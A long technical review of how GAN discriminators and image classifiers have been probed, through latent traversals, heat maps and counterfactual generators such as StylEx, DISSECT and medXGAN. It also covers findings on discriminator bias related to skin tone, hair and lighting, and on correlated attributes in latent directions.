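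ADA also means that the discriminator almost never receives an unaltered image during training, even at modest settings, whereas a traversal consists of unaltered images. Applying the same fixed set of random alterations to every image in a traversal, and averaging each image's scores, would come closer to the training conditions.

A traversal can still be valid if the discriminator has memorised training images, because generated faces are not among those images, but memorisation does affect how to explain the result. Glasses might raise a generated face's score because the face then resembles a few training photographs of people with glasses. A discriminator trained on a different half of the photographs might respond differently. Training one discriminator on each half would test for this, but would take considerable compute.

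### Ranking real faces by score

*Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (Grissom, Lei and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of which visible features correlate with a discriminator's score. It used photographs, without latents, to examine the official StyleGAN3 discriminator, which was pre-trained on FFHQ. StyleGAN3 is a successor to StyleGAN2 and kept its discriminator design.

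In their first study, Grissom and colleagues scored every image in FFHQ and looked at the 100 highest and 100 lowest. The highest-scoring images were mostly bright pictures of light-skinned people, and the lowest-scoring images were all dark. They then had 300 raters judge the race of the people in random samples of these images. The raters perceived 74% of the top 100 as white and none as Black, and they perceived more of the bottom 100 as Black than as any other race.

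They then computed the relative luminance of each photograph, a weighted sum of its colour channels:

Y = 0.2126R + 0.7152G + 0.0722B

The score rose roughly linearly with luminance. It also rose with lighter skin and with redness, and many of the highest-scoring images had pink hair. Very bright photographs and pink hair are both uncommon in FFHQ, so Grissom and colleagues argue that the discriminator's response cannot simply mirror the training data, and they call the response pathological.

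The evidence for that word is incomplete. An optimal discriminator compares real images with generated ones, so pink hair could receive a high score if the generator produced it even more rarely than it occurs in FFHQ. Testing this requires counting pink hair among generated faces, but the argument about frequency uses only the FFHQ photographs.

The low scores of Black faces are harder to explain in this way. If the generator drew Black faces too rarely or badly, real photographs of Black people would differ from its output, and an optimal discriminator would give them high scores. One possible explanation for the low scores is that the generator's darker faces had visible flaws, and the discriminator partly learned to treat darkness as a sign of a generated image, even in real photographs. Another is that the generator produced too many dark images. The scores given to photographs cannot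 distinguish these explanations, because both are about the generator's images.

Grissom and colleagues also say a higher score means "more likely to be a face", but training on the labels "real" and "generated" doesn't fully support that reading. A low score marks a photograph as more like the generator's output, and a discriminator might give one to an ordinary face.

### New photographs and rated traits

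The first study used the discriminator's own training images, so memorisation could have influenced the ranking. For the second, Grissom and colleagues searched Google Images for new images of men and women of three perceived races (Asian, Black and white), with long hair and with buzz cuts. They recruited participants on the website Prolific to label race and to rate skin tone, hair length and other traits from 1 to 7. They dropped images on which fewer than two thirds of the raters agreed about race, removed obvious errors by hand, and cropped the rest to the face. This left 1,043 images, with at least 50 long-haired and 50 short-haired people for each combination of race and gender.

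White men with short hair scored substantially higher than any other group. Asian, Black and white men all scored lower with long hair, though the difference was much smaller for Asian men. Long-haired Black men scored lowest, and their scores varied the most. Among women, hair length made no substantial difference for Asian or white faces, but Black women scored lower with long hair than with short hair. Grissom and colleagues had expected faces with short hair to score lower, because earlier work had found that the typical StyleGAN face is a white woman. They suggest that long hair may hide the outline of the face.

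They also fitted Bayesian linear regressions to these images, which estimate how much each trait contributes to the score when the other measured traits stay fixed. In a regression on each image's average red, green and blue values, red had a strong positive weight, blue a smaller positive one and green a negative one. In another, on the raters' judgements, long hair and dark skin had by far the most negative weights, Eurocentricity (how typically European a face looks) had a positive weight, and masculinity had a weight close to zero.

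Masculinity had a neutral weight, although short-haired white men scored highest of all. A single weight averages over combinations of traits, so it can miss an advantage that exists only for men with one hair length and one skin colour. Grissom and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model cannot capture all such interactions. They also fitted two small decision trees to a balanced sample with 50 images for each race and gender. Both trees split first on redness, and later splits used other colours, skin tone and ratings such as masculinity and Eurocentricity. The researchers take this as evidence that average colour does not account for everything.

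### Why correlated traits limit this design

Photographs of long-haired and short-haired men differ in more than hair length. Long dark hair covers more of the picture and makes it darker. The people may differ in age, facial hair or pose, and search engines may return different kinds of photograph for "long hair" and "buzz cut". For Black men, the researchers also searched for locs, so in that group the comparison of lengths is partly a comparison of hairstyles.

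Adding a trait such as luminance to the regression can correct for its influence, but only if the researchers have measured it and the model has the right form. The separate effects of strongly correlated traits are also hard to estimate precisely. In an ordinary regression with two predictors whose correlation is r, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be without the correlation. At r = 0.9, the variance is about 5.3 times as large.

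Such weights can be confusing, as the colour results show. Green makes up most of luminance, and the score rose with luminance in the FFHQ images, yet green has a negative weight in the regression. The two results come from different sets of photographs, but both could hold even within one set. Brightening a photograph raises red, green and blue together, while the weight for green describes raising green with red and blue fixed, which mainly changes the hue. Grissom and colleagues note that many of their variables are correlated and treat the regressions as corroborating evidence, which seems right. This discriminator does score these groups of photographs differently, but how much of each difference is due to hair, skin or lighting remains uncertain.

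A traversal could narrow this down by giving the same generated man short and long hair while keeping his skin, pose and background as constant as the generator allows. Varying hair length and skin tone together in a grid would also measure their interaction. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) used StyleGAN2 to build such grids, with five hair lengths and five skin tones, to test face classifiers. The same method would work on a discriminator, with its score in place of the classifier's output.

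The photographs would still be useful alongside the latent traversals. If long-haired men are rare in the generator's training data, a latent that lengthens hair may also make the face more feminine. Hair length and femininity would then be correlated in the traversals, as they were in the photographs. The traversals would also test the discriminator only on generated faces, and it may respond differently to photographs. An effect of hair that appeared in both the photographs and the traversals would be much better supported than one that appeared in only one of them.

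### Looking inside the network

*Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* examined the discriminator's units between the image and the score. It used guided backpropagation, which traces a unit's activation back to the pixels and keeps only the positive contributions at each layer. Some units responded to beds and windows, while units in a network with random weights responded to nothing recognisable, so training produced these detectors. But a unit that detects beds can raise the score, lower it or barely affect it, and the guided backpropagation images do not show which.

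Heat maps that start from the score avoid this problem. Wang and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which sums a layer's feature maps, weighting each by how strongly the output depends on it. In StyleGAN2's discriminators, the heat maps highlighted local structure such as edges in the early layers and a single region, such as a cat's face, in the deepest ones. The maps hardly changed when the researchers looked for regions that lowered the score instead of regions that raised it. They therefore show which regions the score depends on, but not whether those regions raise or lower it.

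Li and colleagues also wanted to know whether each pixel pushed the score toward real or generated. They adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among the units of the layer below, then the layer below that, until every pixel has a share. An ordinary classifier has one output per class, and the method starts from the winning class. A discriminator has a single output, so they kept only positive contributions for images judged real and only negative ones for images judged generated. The galaxy's border appeared only in the positive maps. They found this while investigating failed training runs.

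Studies disagree about whether discriminators respond to flaws in an image. Wang and colleagues interpreted their maps as showing that the discriminator focuses on badly drawn regions. *GLeaD* (2022) picked generated images with obvious artefacts, such as stringy shapes behind a portrait and a strange object on a bed, and found that a standard discriminator's map centred on the well-drawn face and bed. However, these images came from a third generator, which neither of the two discriminators being compared had trained against. A discriminator is not trained to detect another generator's faults, so the result may reveal little about how it responds to its own generator's images. In *Attention-Aware Generative Adversarial Networks (ATA-GANs)* (2018), a discriminator separated real from generated microscope images without locating the cell in them, so the evidence a discriminator uses is not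 always in the main subject of the picture.

Discriminator Dreaming, a method from Porres's *Discriminator Synthesis* (2021), starts from a photograph or random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to strengthen the activity of a chosen layer in a StyleGAN2 discriminator. The resulting images show, in exaggerated form, what the layer responds to. The highest-resolution layers generally produced nothing meaningful. Porres intended the method for art and warns that what the network treats as real or fake will not translate into visual features that make sense to people.

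Porres applied the method to two discriminators, one for satellite photographs and one for an artist's work. Both had begun as FFHQ face models before further training on the new images. Their higher-resolution layers produced quite similar pictures, which he attributes to the shared origin. A discriminator's response to some texture may therefore be left over from an earlier dataset and have little to do with its present generator.

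### Discriminators for fast diffusion models

Much recent work on discriminators concerns diffusion models, where a discriminator helps train a fast "student" to imitate a slower "teacher". *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) reviews the discriminator designs, some of which judge pixels while others judge the internal features of a pre-trained diffusion network. *Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* (2025) attaches small trainable networks at several depths of a frozen copy of the teacher and adds noise to each image before judging it. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) also puts a small trainable network on top of frozen teacher features, and reports that none of the alternatives it tried did better.

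These comparisons test which discriminator trains the best student, but they don't identify which visible features the score depends on. The score also depends on the noise level and, in some designs, on the text prompt, so the probing procedure would have to be changed to hold the prompt fixed and average over the same noise samples for every image. Some systems treat photographs or videos as "real", while others use the teacher's output. In the second case, a high score means that an image resembles the teacher's images, so a flaw that the teacher and the student share would not lower it.

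The problem of checkpoints also remains. *Efficient Diffusion Distillation via Embedding Loss* (2026) lists as a drawback of adversarial training that the student's objective shifts with every discriminator update. *FisherDistill* (Bhosale, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the learned discriminator with Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical formula for the direction that best separates two groups, and reports results close to those of adversarial training. A fixed linear direction would be easier to analyse than a deep network, but how it relates to glasses or hair would still depend on the features it combines.

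One search of arXiv and one of the web found no published study that varies a generator's latents one at a time and records the score of the same GAN's discriminator. This is modest evidence of a gap, since the searches could easily have missed such an experiment in a paper on another subject. Among the closest studies, Grissom and colleagues tested a discriminator with photographs, and Li and colleagues tested one with heat maps. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* ranked a generator's latents by their effect on the output of a classifier trained on labels, not a discriminator.

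## What has latent traversal shown about other image classifiers?

Researchers have used traversals mainly on classifiers trained on labels, such as networks that detect smiles in photos of faces or disease in X-rays. These results are easier to judge than a discriminator's because people know roughly what the classifier's output should depend on. For example, a smile classifier should respond to the mouth but not to lipstick. Most of these studies date from 2019 to 2022 and used GANs, which diffusion models have since replaced for most image generation. They are still the closest precedents for probing a discriminator, because they varied chosen latents and measured how a network's output changed.

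### A smile classifier that responds to makeup

In *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) tested a smile classifier they trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. It classified 89.3% of the photographs correctly. They also trained a GAN with 128 latents on the same collection, without using the classifier.

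CelebA labels photographs, not latent codes, for attributes such as makeup and goatees. The researchers therefore trained an encoder, a network that predicts the latent code behind a generated image, and applied it to photographs. For each attribute, they took the codes of 800 photographs with the attribute and 800 without it. They fitted a linear boundary to 80% of these codes and, as in InterFaceGAN, used the direction perpendicular to it as the axis, scaled to length 1.

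In CelebA, smiling is correlated with several other attributes, so a carelessly fitted makeup axis might also make faces smile. Denton and colleagues therefore chose photographs in which smiling was equally common with and without the attribute being studied. They balanced the label "male" in the same way but decided against making an axis for it, because it would have changed several correlated features at once and they thought presenting the results would reinforce stereotypes about how men and women should look.

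Their main measure is the mean change in the classifier's estimated probability of a smile after one full step along an axis. They also counted flips, separately for faces that the classifier first labelled "smiling" and faces that it first labelled "not smiling":

| Axis | "Not smiling" to "smiling" | "Smiling" to "not smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| Heavy makeup | 12.4% | 1.6% |
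| No beard | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Young | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| Stubble | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| Goatee | 0.9% | 12.4% |

Adding facial hair made the classifier less likely to label a face as smiling, and adding makeup made it more likely. The mean change was roughly proportional to the distance moved along an axis.

The classifier's errors on real photographs, listed in the paper's appendix, mostly fit this pattern. Among people who were not smiling, it wrongly reported a smile for 19.0% of those with heavy makeup and 12.3% of those without. Among people who were smiling, it missed the smile for 13.0% of those with a goatee and 6.7% of those without. Age fits less well, because moving along the "young" axis removed more smiles than it added, but in photographs the classifier missed fewer smiles on young faces (6.5%) than on older ones (8.2%). The axis may change something besides age, or the photographs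 of older people may differ in other ways.

Denton and colleagues checked whether the classifier's label changed erratically between similar images by generating faces from latent codes between those of two "smiling" faces. The classifier labelled 98% of these faces "smiling", and it labelled 98% of the faces generated between "not smiling" pairs "not smiling". This makes erratic behaviour unlikely, but it doesn't provide a baseline for the flip rates, because a face halfway between two smiling ones is probably further from the decision boundary than a face shifted in an arbitrary direction.

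When the researchers looked at the images, the expression seemed to stay the same along the axes for youth, blond hair, stubble and makeup. The axis for high cheekbones clearly changed the mouth, so they concluded that it revealed nothing about bias. The makeup axis sometimes added or removed a beard or changed hair length. Since beards also affect this classifier, some of the 12.4% for makeup may be an effect of beards, and the table's rows should not be read as six separate findings.

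Denton and colleagues suggest using human raters to identify what else each axis changes. They also suggest training the generator on a larger and more diverse set of faces than the classifier's. In their experiment, the generator and classifier were both trained on CelebA, so both could learn the same link between makeup and smiling.

### Editing faces by hand

In *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) objected to automatically fitted axes of this kind. They made such axes for StyleGAN2 and applied them to a different smile classifier, which scores images from −1 (not smiling) to 1 (smiling). Their makeup axis also changed the shape of the face, the facial hair and the expression. They argue that when so many things change at once, averages over many traversals are also hard to interpret.

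Their alternative is a program that lets a person edit a face and see the classifier's score immediately. StyleGAN2 uses a style at each layer, up to 18 for the largest images. The user replaces some of these with styles from other faces, or blends the two. To test whether makeup affects the score, the user picks a face of similar age and pose with more makeup. If an edit also changes the mouth, the user can reject it and try another.

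In one example, heat maps for a smile classifier highlighted almost only the area around the mouth, which would reassure most people. The classifier's prediction for this face was uncertain, but it changed to a confident "not smiling" with darker skin and hair and a confident "smiling" with moderate makeup. The mouth looked nearly the same throughout. The eyes were slightly larger in the darker version, which Kirchler and colleagues say may have influenced the result.

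Other faces gave different results. Darker skin made no difference to one face that the classifier already labeled with high confidence, and makeup lowered the score of another. Closing an open mouth reduced the classifier's confidence only slightly, while adding a faint smile to a serious face changed the classification. The effect of a change depends on the face's other features, and an average over many faces would hide these interactions.

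These examples show that makeup can change how a classifier labels a particular face, but not how often it does. The researchers chose a handful of faces and edits, and a user who keeps trying edits until the score changes will find striking cases in almost any classifier. Kirchler and colleagues acknowledge that users may still see what they expect. Checking by eye also removes only the side effects that people notice.

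Hand editing reduces the labelling needed. Kirchler and colleagues point out that *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, which had people check its generated faces, needed about 520,000 manual annotations. That many would be impractical for medical images, where every annotator has to be an expert.

### Training the generator together with the classifier

The generators in these two studies learned to draw faces without input from the classifier, so they may be unable to draw some of the features the classifier depends on. *Introducing StylEx* (Lang and Mosseri, 2022) gives the example of retinal photographs. An ordinary GAN trained on them may leave out the fine details that indicate disease, because an image can look like a retina without those details.

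StylEx, the method from *Explaining in Style*, brings the classifier into the generator's training. For each training image x, it works as follows:

1. The classifier gives its output C(x).
2. An encoder turns x into a code w.
3. The system joins C(x) to w, and linear maps turn the combination into styles, as in StyleGAN2.
4. The generator uses the styles to draw a reconstruction x′.
5. One part of the loss penalises differences between x and x′. It compares their pixels, their encoded codes, and their appearance according to a learned measure of visual similarity.
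6. Another part penalises any difference between C(x) and C(x′).
7. A discriminator, as usual, pushes the reconstructions to look real.

Step 6 forces the generator to draw the signs of disease. If the generator smoothed them away, the classifier would give the reconstruction a different output from the original, and the loss would rise. Step 3 also helps, because it makes every style depend partly on the classifier's output.

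A program then searches for the style coordinates that most affect the classifier's score. It takes a set of images that the classifier has given the same label, moves each coordinate of each image up and down, and records the change in the score for that label. It averages these changes over the images, discards any coordinate that lowers the average score in both directions, and picks the one with the largest effect. It then sets aside the images on which this coordinate had a large effect and repeats the search on the rest. This gives a more varied list than a simple ranking would, because each later coordinate is chosen only for its effect on the images still left.

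The researchers tested seven classifiers this way, and for six of them they measured how often changing up to ten coordinates could flip the verdict. They used 1,000 images for each classifier, and compared StylEx with the same search on a StyleGAN2 trained without the classifier:

| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | Generator trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
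| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 100% |

The extra training made little difference for faces, presumably because an ordinary StyleGAN2 already generates the relevant features well. It was essential for retinas, because the ordinary generator produced only images that the classifier labelled healthy, so there was nothing for the search to find. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates was rarely enough to change the classification, but changing 40 did so for 94% of images.

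*Explaining in Style* also tested Wu and colleagues' method of picking style channels, which selects those whose values differ most between labelled groups. Changing channels picked this way from a standard StyleGAN2 flipped only 14.3% of perceived-gender classifications, compared with 82.7% when the search directly measured each coordinate's effect on the classifier. A feature can differ greatly between two classes without the classifier using it. The same is probably true of discriminators, so it would be a mistake to look only at latents that differ between high-scoring and low-scoring images.

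### Can people tell what a coordinate does?

The StylEx researchers ran two tests with human participants. In one, people saw two animations of the same coordinate changing in different images, then chose which of two further animations showed that coordinate. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. For the top six coordinates, participants were right 98% of the time for the age classifier, 96% for gender, 93% for cats and dogs, and 92% for leaves. With the channels chosen by Wu and colleagues' method, the figures were 85%, 78%, 65% and 91%, respectively.

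In the other test, participants described the most prominent change in one to four words. For all but one of the StylEx coordinates, all the descriptions shared a word. This was true of fewer than half of the other method's coordinates. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the coordinate that most affected the age classifier.

Kirchler and colleagues also tested FairFace, a published age classifier. When they edited the glasses out of a few faces, its age estimates changed only slightly and in no consistent direction. This is compatible with the other result because the two classifiers were trained differently. Finding out whether glasses affect a particular network therefore requires testing that network.

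The participants' answers are good evidence that each coordinate has a consistent visible effect, but they provide little information about side effects. Participants were asked for the most prominent change, so a coordinate that added glasses and slightly altered skin texture would have passed, because everyone would have said "glasses". How much of the score change was due to the skin would have remained unknown.

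StylEx can also explain single images, and the coordinates that matter most for one image are often not those with the largest average effect. For one leaf, changing any one of three coordinates alone had only a small effect, but changing all three together flipped the classification between healthy and sick. Someone who changed one latent at a time and counted only flips would have missed all three.

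Lang and Mosseri warn that the method "explains a classifier, not reality". If adding glasses makes a classifier predict an older age, this shows that the classifier learned from its data to associate glasses with age, whether or not older people wear them more often.

### Learning several traversals at once

StylEx searches for traversals in a generator it has already trained, whereas *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) trains its generator to produce them. The generator receives an image, the number k of a traversal, and a target α between 0 and 1. It must alter the image so that the classifier's probability becomes α, and each traversal is supposed to do this in a different way. For a skin lesion that the classifier calls benign, one traversal might make the edges jagged and another might make the colour uneven, each changing the classification to malignant.

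Most parts of the training loss resemble those of StylEx. The generator has to produce the target probability, make realistic images, and return the original image when the target equals the classifier's original output. It also has to be able to undo its own changes. But a generator could meet these requirements by making the same change in every traversal, so Ghandeharioun and colleagues add another network, the concept disentangler. It takes the image before and after a change and predicts which traversal made it. The generator's loss is lower when these predictions are correct, which pushes the traversals to differ from one another. Voynov and Babenko's reconstructor serves a similar purpose for the directions of an already trained generator.

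The experiments are valuable because the researchers knew in advance what each classifier ought to depend on. In the simplest, the images showed coloured shapes in a room, and the label was positive if the shape was red or the floor was cyan. DISSECT's two traversals revealed both rules, as one turned the floor cyan and the other turned the shape red. For comparison, the researchers extended an earlier single-traversal method to learn several traversals, but both of its traversals revealed the same rule.

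Another experiment used more than 2,600 artificial pictures of skin lesions. Malignant lesions had irregular shapes, jagged borders, uneven colours or a large size. As in some real collections, surgical markings appeared next to malignant lesions more often than benign ones, and a classifier trained on the pictures learned to use the markings. DISSECT produced traversals for asymmetry, borders and colour, and another that added surgical markings, which showed that the classifier was using them. The extended earlier method found only one vague mixture of features.

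In the third experiment, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained a smile classifier on CelebA photographs selected so that everyone who smiled had blond hair or a fringe, and everyone who didn't had dark hair and no fringe. One of DISSECT's traversals mainly turned the hair blond, and the other seemed to be adding a fringe without changing the colour.

To measure how distinct the traversals were, the researchers trained a new network to recognise which one had changed an image. On the face images, it recognised 96% of the changes made by DISSECT's traversals and 15% of those made by the extended earlier method. For the skin lesions, the figures were 75% and 0.7%. As with Voynov and Babenko's directions, a traversal that is easy to recognise may still change more than one feature.

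A further check tested whether another new network could tell DISSECT's images from real ones. Its accuracy on the faces was 49%, about the same as guessing. But its precision and recall were both 0, so it seems to have put practically every image in one class. The generated faces may have been too realistic to detect, or the network may have failed to learn.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues say that DISSECT may not find all of a classifier's biases, that some traversals may have no clear meaning, and that they have not tested whether the traversals make sense to people. DISSECT's generator also trains until its traversals move the classifier to the target, so a strong response shows mainly that the training worked. The traversals do show which visible changes were enough to produce that response. By contrast, Denton and colleagues could measure how often a goatee flipped a smile classification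 (12.4%) because their generator was not trained to flip any.

### Separating anatomy from disease

In *Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Traversal*, Dravid and Katsaggelos (2021) wanted to explain a network that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays with about 75% accuracy. They built a generator to show what a scan of the same patient would look like without the disease. It takes two groups of latents, z₁ for the structure of the lungs and z₂ for the disease. Every number in z₂ is 0 for a healthy image. z₂ is random for a diseased image because the disease can appear in the same lungs in many ways.

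Training adds one term to the usual GAN loss V:

V − average of log p_C(y | G(z₁, z₂))

Here y is the intended class, healthy or diseased, and p_C is the probability the classifier gives that class. The classifier stays fixed, and the generator lowers this loss by producing images that the classifier assigns to the intended class.

To explain a real X-ray, the researchers search for values of z₁ and z₂ that reproduce both the image and the classifier's output. Setting z₂ to 0 then gives a healthy version of the same lungs. Increasing z₂ from 0 in small steps produces a traversal along which the classifier's probability of COVID-19 rises steadily.

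As a test, the researchers generated one healthy and three diseased images for each of 1,000 sets of lungs, and the classifier agreed with the intended class in 91.15% of cases. Dravid and Katsaggelos compare this with 50% for random guessing. But a classifier that always answered "diseased" would have scored 75%, because three-quarters of the images were diseased, so the result is good but less impressive than it looks next to 50%.

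*medXGAN*, a longer version of the work by Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues, adds brain scans with and without tumours. It also reports the area under the curve, a measure on which always giving the same answer scores 0.5, however many images each class has. The generated X-rays scored 0.980 and the generated brain scans 0.995.

The researchers compared medXGAN with Grad-CAM, the heat-map method described in the previous section. For medXGAN, they found the important pixels by subtracting the healthy version of a scan from the diseased one. They then replaced the pixels each method identified with the scan's average brightness. Replacing medXGAN's pixels lowered the classifier's probability of disease by an average of 0.97 for brain scans and 0.91 for X-rays, compared with 0.89 and 0.83 for Grad-CAM's. The results varied enough between images that the two methods' ranges overlapped. In one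 brain scan, medXGAN marked two tumours, while Grad-CAM marked one tumour and an eye.

The method depends on reproducing the patient's scan accurately. For two unusually zoomed-in images, the reconstruction kept the rough structure but lost much of the detail. An explanation based on such a reconstruction describes a different image from the patient's scan. The amount of training data also matters. The researchers had about 15,000 X-rays but only about 2,000 brain scans, and the generated X-rays were much more faithful than the generated brain scans. When data are limited, Dravid and colleagues suggest data augmentation or transfer learning, which starts from a generator already trained on other images.

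The separation between anatomy and disease is also less certain than the latents' names suggest. Dravid and colleagues justify it with InfoGAN's bound on mutual information, replacing the network Q with the classifier. This rewards z₂ for controlling the classifier's output, but no term in the loss penalises z₂ for also moving a rib or changing the brightness. The evidence that the anatomy stays fixed comes from looking at examples. The traversal also can't separate one sign of disease from another, because it scales all the numbers in z₂ together (10 for X-rays and 100 for brain scans).

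### An independent generator or a fitted one?

The studies differ most in whether the generator is trained using the classifier. Training a generator without the classifier doesn't favour changes that affect the classifier's output, so the effects of those changes can be read as measurements. However, the generator may be unable to produce the features the classifier uses, as with the retinas. A generator trained using the classifier can produce those features, but its training has selected them for their effect on the output.

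*medXGAN* shows how strong this fitting can be. Its COVID-19 classifier labeled 75.0% of real X-rays correctly, but it assigned the intended class to 93.7% of generated ones. For brain scans, the figures were 85.2% and 99.2%. Dravid and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the generator has captured what the classifier learned. It also means that the classifier finds the generated images much more clear-cut than real ones, so its response to them probably overstates how strongly it responds to the same features in real patients' images.

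A fitted generator could also learn to change the classifier's score with faint patterns that people don't notice, because its loss rewards the classifier's response regardless of how the generator produces it.

The StylEx results suggest trying an independent generator first. Researchers can test it by checking whether the classifier's outputs for its images cover the same range as those for real images. The retinal generator would have failed this test because the classifier called all its images healthy. A fitted generator is less necessary if the independent one passes. If it fails, a fitted generator can suggest which features matter, and researchers can then measure the size of their effects on edited photographs.

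A GAN's generator learns from the discriminator throughout training, but its loss rewards a high score on every image, whatever the latent code. Unlike the training used in StylEx and DISSECT, this loss doesn't encourage the generator to develop a latent that moves the score up and down.

### Starting from the classifier's own features

Another approach is to change the classifier's internal features directly and use a generator only to illustrate the change. *Linking in Style* (Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube, 2024) does this for ResNet-50, which classifies photographs into a thousand categories. The study uses StyleGAN-XL, which can draw all of these categories. Earlier GANs usually drew only one kind of object well, so explaining a classifier with many categories would have required a lot of retraining.

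Wehrheim and colleagues use a trained generator and a trained classifier without training either further. They generate 5,000 images for each of several categories and record the generator's code w and the activations r in the classifier's second-to-last layer for each image. Then they fit a linear regression that predicts w from r. To see what a unit in that layer represents, they raise or lower its activation for an image, use the regression to convert the changed activations to a code, and generate a new image from that code. When they left r unchanged, the generated images looked very similar to the originals.

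The method can also search for a counterfactual image. It looks for a small change to r that raises another category's score and lowers the original category's score, while keeping the code w similar. The search stops when the classifier assigns the new image to the other category, or after 2,000 steps.

Wehrheim and colleagues also measure what changed instead of relying on a person to name it. A segmentation network divides each image into nine parts, such as eyes and tongue, and the program records each part's area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle. That gives 45 measurements per image. To express how concentrated a change is, they compute

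s = (√k − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√k − 1)

where x lists the changes in k measurements, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of their sizes, and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If only one of nine areas changes, s is 1. If all nine change equally, s is 0. If the eyes change by 1 unit and two other parts by half a unit each, s is about 0.68. The same calculation would work for an ordinary traversal and would give a figure for its visible side effects, though it covers only what the 45 measurements can register.

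*Latent Space Explanation by Intervention* (Gat, Lorberbom and colleagues, 2022) also starts inside the classifier, by compressing one of its hidden layers into a list of binary values. The classifier was trained on faces. Flipping some of these values changes the hidden layer. The rest of the classifier then computes a new answer from the changed layer, and a separate network generates an image from it. In the paper's examples, changing whether a face was classified as "attractive" also changed its apparent age and gender.

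In this design, the classifier computes its new answer from the altered hidden layer, not from the picture, so unintended changes in the picture cannot affect the answer. The picture could still be misleading, because the network that generates it might show something other than what changed the answer. Gat and colleagues recognise this problem and add a loss term that encourages the generating network to rely on the same information as the classifier. Wehrheim and colleagues have a similar problem, because their regression also picks up any image properties that tended to occur with a unit's activity in the training images. Feeding the picture back into the classifier would test whether the picture produces the expected answer, but unintended changes in the picture could then affect the result.

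### Diffusion models and text instructions

Newer methods for making counterfactual images often use diffusion models. These models can add noise to a photograph and then remove it step by step, while guidance steers the result. They can therefore edit a wide range of photographs without first finding a GAN code that reproduces each one, a step that was a weak point of medXGAN.

The guidance can come from the classifier. At each step, the program adjusts the image to move the classifier towards a different answer, and the diffusion model keeps the image looking realistic. As with a fitted generator, the changes are selected for their effect on the classifier. The guidance can also be a text instruction, such as "add glasses". This is closer to the approach of Denton and colleagues, since a person names the feature and the classifier plays no part in the edit. Wehrheim and colleagues mention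 text-guided methods that look for images that are difficult for a classifier, and others that identify the features it is sensitive to.

A text instruction replaces the labelled photographs that Denton and colleagues needed, but it does not guarantee that only the requested feature will change. If the glasses in a model's training images are mostly on older people, the model may add a few wrinkles along with the glasses. There is also no set list of latents to vary one at a time. The nearest equivalent of a traversal is to increase the strength of one instruction gradually while keeping the photograph, the random noise and all other settings the same.

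## Why does moving along one latent axis change more than one thing in the image?

An ordinary GAN's training does not penalise a latent that adds glasses and also ages the face. Some of these side effects come from the training photographs, others from how generators build images, and a few from settings the experimenter controls.

### Features that go together in the photographs

In CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of the celebrity photographs, older men are more likely to wear glasses. Shen and colleagues compared five attributes in this dataset and found that gender, age and glasses are correlated, while pose and smile are almost independent of the others. They found much the same correlations in faces generated by a Progressive GAN trained on the dataset, and in the angles between the directions they had fitted in its latent space. The GAN reproduces these correlations because its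 training rewards matching the photographs.

*Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* (Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues, 2021) shows how an axis fitted to one attribute also captures attributes correlated with it. Among the generated faces, those with glasses were mostly older men and those without were mostly young women, so the boundary between the two groups also partly separates old from young and male from female.

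To measure the result, they refitted InterFaceGAN's directions and re-scored 2,000 faces. An attribute classifier rated each face before and after a step of fixed length, and they averaged the changes. Positive numbers mean more glasses, more male, more smiling and younger:

| Direction | Glasses | Gender | Smile | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.39 | 0.34 | −0.06 | −0.29 |
| Gender | 0.09 | 0.50 | −0.06 | −0.22 |
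| Smile | −0.03 | −0.07 | 0.37 | −0.02 |
| Age | −0.04 | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.15 |

The glasses direction changes the gender score almost as much as the glasses score, and the age direction changes the gender score about twice as much as the age score. Someone who measured a discriminator's response along these two directions and attributed one effect to glasses and the other to age would partly be measuring the effect of gender in both cases.

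InterFaceGAN's model treats each attribute's score as proportional to the code's distance from that attribute's boundary. Under this model, no direction could change the age score more than the age direction does, but the glasses direction changes it by 0.29 and the age direction by only 0.15. This is probably because the age step went towards youth and most of the faces were already young, so their scores had little room to rise. Side effects therefore depend on the starting face, which way one moves along the axis, and the angle between the two axes.

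Shen and colleagues also found that editing glasses raised the age score a lot, while editing age barely changed the glasses score. This asymmetry could come simply from how common each attribute is. Suppose that of every 100 faces, 30 are older and 5 wear glasses, and 4 of those 5 are older. Then 80% of the people with glasses are older, but only 13% of the older people have glasses. An axis fitted to glasses will therefore point strongly towards age, while one fitted to age is much less likely to add glasses.

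Doubinsky and colleagues then tested how much of the problem came from the choice of example faces. They resampled the generated faces so that all 16 combinations of the four attributes were about equally common, and drew a new glasses direction from the average code without glasses to the average code with them. With the same generator, the same step now changed glasses by 0.32, gender by 0.07 and age by −0.07, so most of the measured side effect had come from the axis, not the generator.

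This comparison is imperfect because the new directions also came from a different fitting method, and because the same classifier supplied the labels for balancing and scored the edits. If glasses alone raise that classifier's age estimate, as they did for the age classifier in the StylEx study, a direction that added glasses and made the face slightly younger would appear to have no effect on age. Balancing also doesn't control for unlabelled features, such as skin texture or background.

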